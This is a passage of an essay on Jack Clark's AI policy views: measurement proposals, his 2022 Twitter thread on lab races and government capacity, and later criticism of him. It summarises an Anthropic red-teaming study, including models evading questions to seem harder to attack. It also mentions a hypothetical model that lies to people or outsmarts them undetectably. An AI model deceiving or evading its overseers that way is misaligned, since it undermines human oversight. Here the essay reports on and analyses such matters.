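On the automatic score, only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. When workers rated their own success, the researchers found no clear trend with size for any of the four types. The automatic score also favours the models trained with feedback, because they were trained to score well on it. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, but the researchers thought this was partly because they dodged questions.

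People also did not agree very well on what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, their ratings and the original worker's had an agreement score of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. The workers never tried to make the models write malicious code, and often nobody could tell whether a worker knew enough chemistry to judge a dangerous answer. The researchers reported these problems and released the full set of attacks, with possible personal information removed, so that others could check their work. They noted that most companies have strong reasons to keep such results private, and called for shared standards for running these tests and publishing the findings.

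The two Anthropic papers support Clark's case for more measurement, but they make the government plan look harder to carry out. Officials would need to search for abilities that no benchmark covers, using tests that careful researchers disagree about.

In March 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude, Clark wrote in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, that the 2021 plan was what policymakers would hear from Anthropic. The paper itself had not presented the proposal as company policy, though it gave his affiliation and thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for discussions and feedback.

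In *Import AI 446*, Clark (2026) named three teams he had built at Anthropic to measure AI systems: the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. In 2021 he and Whittlestone had predicted that if governments didn't build their own monitoring, companies would probably fund measurement that served their commercial interests. Anthropic's teams fit at least the part of that prediction about company funding, though publishing data, as the red-teaming researchers did, gives outsiders some way to check the measurements.

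Governments and outside groups measure much more in 2026 than they did in 2021. British government testers examine leading companies' models, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Beijing institutes have built safety tests that cover deception and loss of control. The research group METR tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Clark credits METR's chart of the results with helping people see how fast AI is progressing. He still thinks governments need better ways to account for compute, cheaper tests for AI agents and audits that protect companies' private information.

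## The August 2022 Twitter thread on AI policy, and other tweets

Clark wrote his papers for officials and kept them polite, but he was much blunter on Twitter. On 6 August 2022, six months after the Anthropic paper on predictability, he offered to post one "spicy take" (a deliberately provocative opinion) about AI policy for every like, but he stopped at 80. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommended the thread soon afterwards and warned readers that it did not contain 1,602 takes. He also joked, in a remark preserved on an archive page headed *Anthropic*, that an AI policy leader making a plan that an extreme scenario would break was probably a metaphor for something.

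Clark and Whittlestone wrote in their paper that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. In the thread, Clark called Western governments "unfathomably behind the frontier" and doubted that they could regulate AI at all. He compared working in AI to being an expert on housing debt just before the global financial crisis.

The full text of this thread comes from a repost on another website. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*, reproduces 19 of the takes in almost identical words, so the wording is probably reliable. But Clark's tweets survive unevenly, because people copy a popular thread far more often than a link to a survey or a reply to a colleague. A collection of popular tweets can't show how often he raised a subject or whether he was usually this blunt, and offering one provocative opinion per like encourages exaggeration.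 Selecting from the thread can also change the impression it gives. The forum post includes several takes on measurement and on tedious policy meetings, but omits the ones about labs racing each other and about people who wanted to keep governments ignorant.

### Numbers, and what nobody can measure

Clark thought one of the best ways to change policy was to quantify something. By his own estimate, he spent 30% of his life turning data from research papers into graphs to "create facts, then push them into the discourse". He said people stopped paying attention when an argument relied mostly on rhetoric. He had gained a fair amount of influence just by turning up for years and working on measurement and monitoring, and it scared him that one person could do this.

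He complained that governments often didn't know how much they spent on AI, even on civilian projects, and said he had been trying for years to get accurate figures through the AI Index. He also said policymakers assumed that someone could accurately measure whether a system was fair, and were writing regulations that no existing technology could enforce. He thought people talked so much about bias partly because they could at least measure and audit it, while nobody discussed many of the long-term problems because nobody knew what to do about them.

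This is awkward for Clark's own method, because if numbers influence policy, officials will pay most attention to problems that researchers can measure, and he thought some of the worst problems could not be measured. Developers have to find a large model's unexpected and frightening abilities after training it and before releasing it, a task he called incredibly difficult and "possibly intractable". In his final take, he imagined a model that lies to people or outsmarts them in a way they can't effectively measure.

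Clark wrote that governments and civil society groups might already have access to leading models, but needed to pay for people to help them explore. He advised them to "hire a Virgil", after the poet who guides Dante through hell. He was less hopeful about independent auditors, because government funding was hard to arrange and most people who could run a private auditing company either wouldn't do it full-time or thought they could do more at an AI company.

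These takes fit Anthropic fairly well, because Clark was partly describing his job. The take about testing a model between training and release also matches Claude's situation that summer. Readers couldn't have known this, and Clark could have written the same thing based only on the company's predictability paper.

### Computing power and democracy

Clark wrote that anyone with access to decent compute could see the sorts of models that would be everywhere in three to five years, which gave them a large advantage over everyone else. He said that researchers could not study some problems in small models at all, and that those who used only small models had mistaken ideas about how large ones behave. He recommended *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods using more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.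 Clark thought this would make huge parts of AI research irrelevant.

The head start may have been shorter than Clark suggested. Elsewhere in the thread, he expected criminals to have AI-written malware in one or two years, based on how long open-source developers took to copy private models. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the thread.

Clark had often warned in the newsletter that a few companies controlled the largest models. In the thread he blamed capitalism, arguing that companies build AI because it is expensive and they have the money. He called this anti-democratic and dismissed most talk of democratising AI as public relations. He thought AI policy was undemocratic too, because companies could pay people to attend meetings all the time and gradually shift the range of acceptable opinion. If nothing changed, he expected something like *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's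 novel about a future America run largely by private businesses.

Clark repeated his worry about universities' dependence on companies and said this dependence would probably grow. Academics who stayed at universities tended to choose research that did not need thousands of chips, and he expected the next generation to join industry if they wanted to study the biggest systems. He also said that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models.

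The thread comes close to giving a reason for founding Anthropic, though it doesn't mention the company's funding round that spring. Clark wrote that companies were probably one of the most effective ways to build decent AI systems, because they had money, could move quickly and had fewer stakeholders than governments. He called this a "societal failing". A founder who thought he was making the best of a bad system might say this, but so might someone without a company. He also said that nobody had worked out whether companies, governments or some mixture should deploy very large models. A reader could infer that Anthropic needed a lot of computing power, which the company had already announced, but not what it would do with the results.

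### Races between the labs

Clark wrote that many developers of advanced AI felt they were in a race. Half of them were desperately trying to stop it, he wrote, and some were privately trying to win. Most powerful people in AI, as in any field, had gained their power by winning races, and privately thought they should win this one too. He added that some leaders of the largest labs cared a lot about safety and that others "barely care about it".

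Clark saw little to slow AI organisations down. They were quickly gathering money and power, and he wasn't sure they had the right incentives to give any of it up. Intellectual property and antitrust laws discouraged them from working together on socially useful projects. Researchers left important details out of their papers, so people at rival labs spent time looking for those details. He added that nearly everyone in AI thought they were one of the good people, and that it was statistically unlikely that all of them were.

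He also wrote that labs had for years tried to make models safe by building them first and then adding safety tools around them. Now, he said, labs were using human feedback to train values directly into models, and each organisation was choosing those values by its own staff's tastes.

Clark didn't name any lab in his takes about racing, so they aren't a clear guide to Anthropic. Amodei later said that he had held Claude back to avoid setting off a race, which would put Anthropic among the people trying to stop it. Clark did not claim that in the thread, and he had just told everyone to distrust the description "one of the good people".

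The remark about values applies more clearly to Anthropic, which had published research on training with human feedback and so had to be included in "everyone". The company later released the written principles it used to train Claude. Alexander welcomed the openness but found some of the choices potentially frightening, such as telling the model to prefer answers with fewer "microaggressions" (see the passages collected under *Anthropic*). Publishing the principles let outsiders criticise the company's tastes, but the company still chose the principles.

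### What people in AI would not say in public

Clark wrote that it was "functionally impossible" to discuss the problems of AI alignment in a broad public forum, and that people who tried could expect abuse. Inside the field, he wrote, worry about "information hazards" (ideas that might be dangerous to spread) made some very clever people unproductive and afraid to think. But he believed a few such ideas might really be dangerous, and he found it hard to tell sensible caution from paranoia.

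He was exaggerating about public discussion, since he raised alignment several times in this thread and had defended spending on it in the newsletter. His more specific complaint was that government officials did not listen to safety advocates who failed to acknowledge that AI was a real competition among nations. He also argued that many of the most robust-looking solutions were wildly ambitious, since they required the US and China to share everything about their systems' capabilities, and someone to monitor all software on all computers.

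Clark wrote that a surprisingly large part of policy work at big technology companies was getting governments to look in one direction and away from another area of progress. He said some companies kept their policy staff away from engineers, and that engineers wrote to him asking for introductions to their own colleagues.

In the most striking of these takes, Clark wrote that some people working on frontier AI policy thought governments, especially the US government, should have almost no understanding of how fast AI was advancing, because it was safer for companies to handle it alone. He said he disagreed, which fits his monitoring proposal. He didn't identify these people, who could have worked at Anthropic, a rival or neither. His disagreement also doesn't show how much he wanted Anthropic to tell governments about its own unreleased models, which the monitoring proposal had mostly left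 out.

### How readers responded

Alexander recommended the thread, though he said Clark's perspective differed somewhat from his own. The recommendation seems to come from his post of 8 August, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) also carried. In it he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and said that AI safety already worked like this. He considered whether people who feared AI should turn against the companies building it, but noted that a campaign to shame them would most harm DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took safety arguments seriously. He also wrote that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic, still months away from having a product, had already started building the kind of dangerous technology it was meant to prevent.

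Adam Thierer, a technology policy writer, published *Responses to Jack Clark's AI Policy Tweetstorm* on Medium on 8 August. He explained his general position later that month in *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022). Like Clark, he thought technology moved too fast for lawmakers. Instead of new regulation, he favoured "soft law", meaning guidelines, best practices and other commitments that are not legally binding. He cited a survey by legal scholars at Arizona State University, who found 634 such AI programmes from 2016 to 2019 and broad agreement among them on values such as transparency and security. For companies that did harm anyway, he pointed to existing law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, other agencies can recall products, and injured people can sue.

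Clark's thread contains an objection to this. He wrote that norms and best practices work only on people with a reason to adopt them, such as companies protecting their reputations. The existing law that Thierer relies on can deal with companies that a court can reach after the damage, but it does much less about an anonymous criminal using a freely available model. Agreeing that AI should be unbiased also doesn't provide the missing test for fairness. But Clark's complaint about unenforceable rules supports Thierer on the timing of regulation, because it is a good reason not to write those rules yet.

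Another blogger responded to Clark's comments on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a vague term for AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Clark had said that discussing AGI tended to be pointless because people defined it so differently, and that the word worked more like a shibboleth, a way to tell who belongs to a group. The blogger asked whether it had ever been anything else. In the blogger's account, researchers who felt that AI had become stale and too specialised adopted the term in the 1990s to stand for the field's original ambition, but nobody could describe a mechanism that would achieve it. The blogger was less convinced by Sutton's lesson. Human thought plainly uses systems of symbols, including language, and the blogger doubted that current neural networks could handle them. Clark's objection to symbolic methods was more practical. People often argued for them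 in policy meetings, but he knew of few benchmarks, if any, where they did well.

### The later dispute over how openly he discussed risk

In May 2024, at the Hill & Valley Forum on AI security, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open-ended question about policy. A commenter on LessWrong later complained that Clark had said his top priority was getting the government to deploy AI successfully, and had not mentioned AGI, misalignment or threats to human survival. The commenter concluded that Clark either did not care much about misalignment or was not being very honest with policymakers.

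Clark did mention danger at the event. He said very powerful systems might have national security uses or misuses and needed tests before companies put them on the market. Beyond that, he thought the country could mostly rely on existing law and testing procedures. He also said the greatest risk was America not using AI. The commenter was right that he left out misalignment, but the reason may not have been indifference or dishonesty. Clark had written in 2022 that officials ignored safety arguments that overlooked competition between countries. He may have been following his own advice, though that explanation would probably not satisfy someone who wanted him to be frank.

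*GPT2, Five Years On*, also on LessWrong, defends this kind of policy work. It lists testimony to Congress, the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and help for Anthropic's research teams in producing evidence for the public. It argues that disputes over AI policy depend heavily on assumptions about how fast particular capabilities will advance, so it is useful whatever happens for more people, including some linked to governments, to track those capabilities. This is a good case for measurement, but it does not really answer the complaint, because a government can receive years of test results without learning what most worries the company that produced them.

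Clark returned to the subject in a retrospective on GPT-2, which Willison quoted in June 2024. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's abilities and effects more systematically. In 2022 he had mostly worried that governments were too weak, but he now urged extreme caution about giving them new powers, because they rarely give power back.

Clark then promised that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about their views, especially on how quickly powerful systems were arriving (Willison, *5 Questions for Jack Clark*). His official language changed less. When a congressman asked about military uses of AI, Clark replied that Anthropic was building systems to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" (*Questions for the Record*, 2025), much as the company had put it in its first funding notice.

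A month after those answers, Clark faced the opposite complaint. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that he had shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded on 14 October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks's claim about motive is hard to test from outside, but Clark had already expressed fear about AI in the August 2022 thread, before Anthropic had a product to protect. He said then that the pace of progress made him nervous, and that governments' failure to keep up was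 "genuine nightmare fuel".
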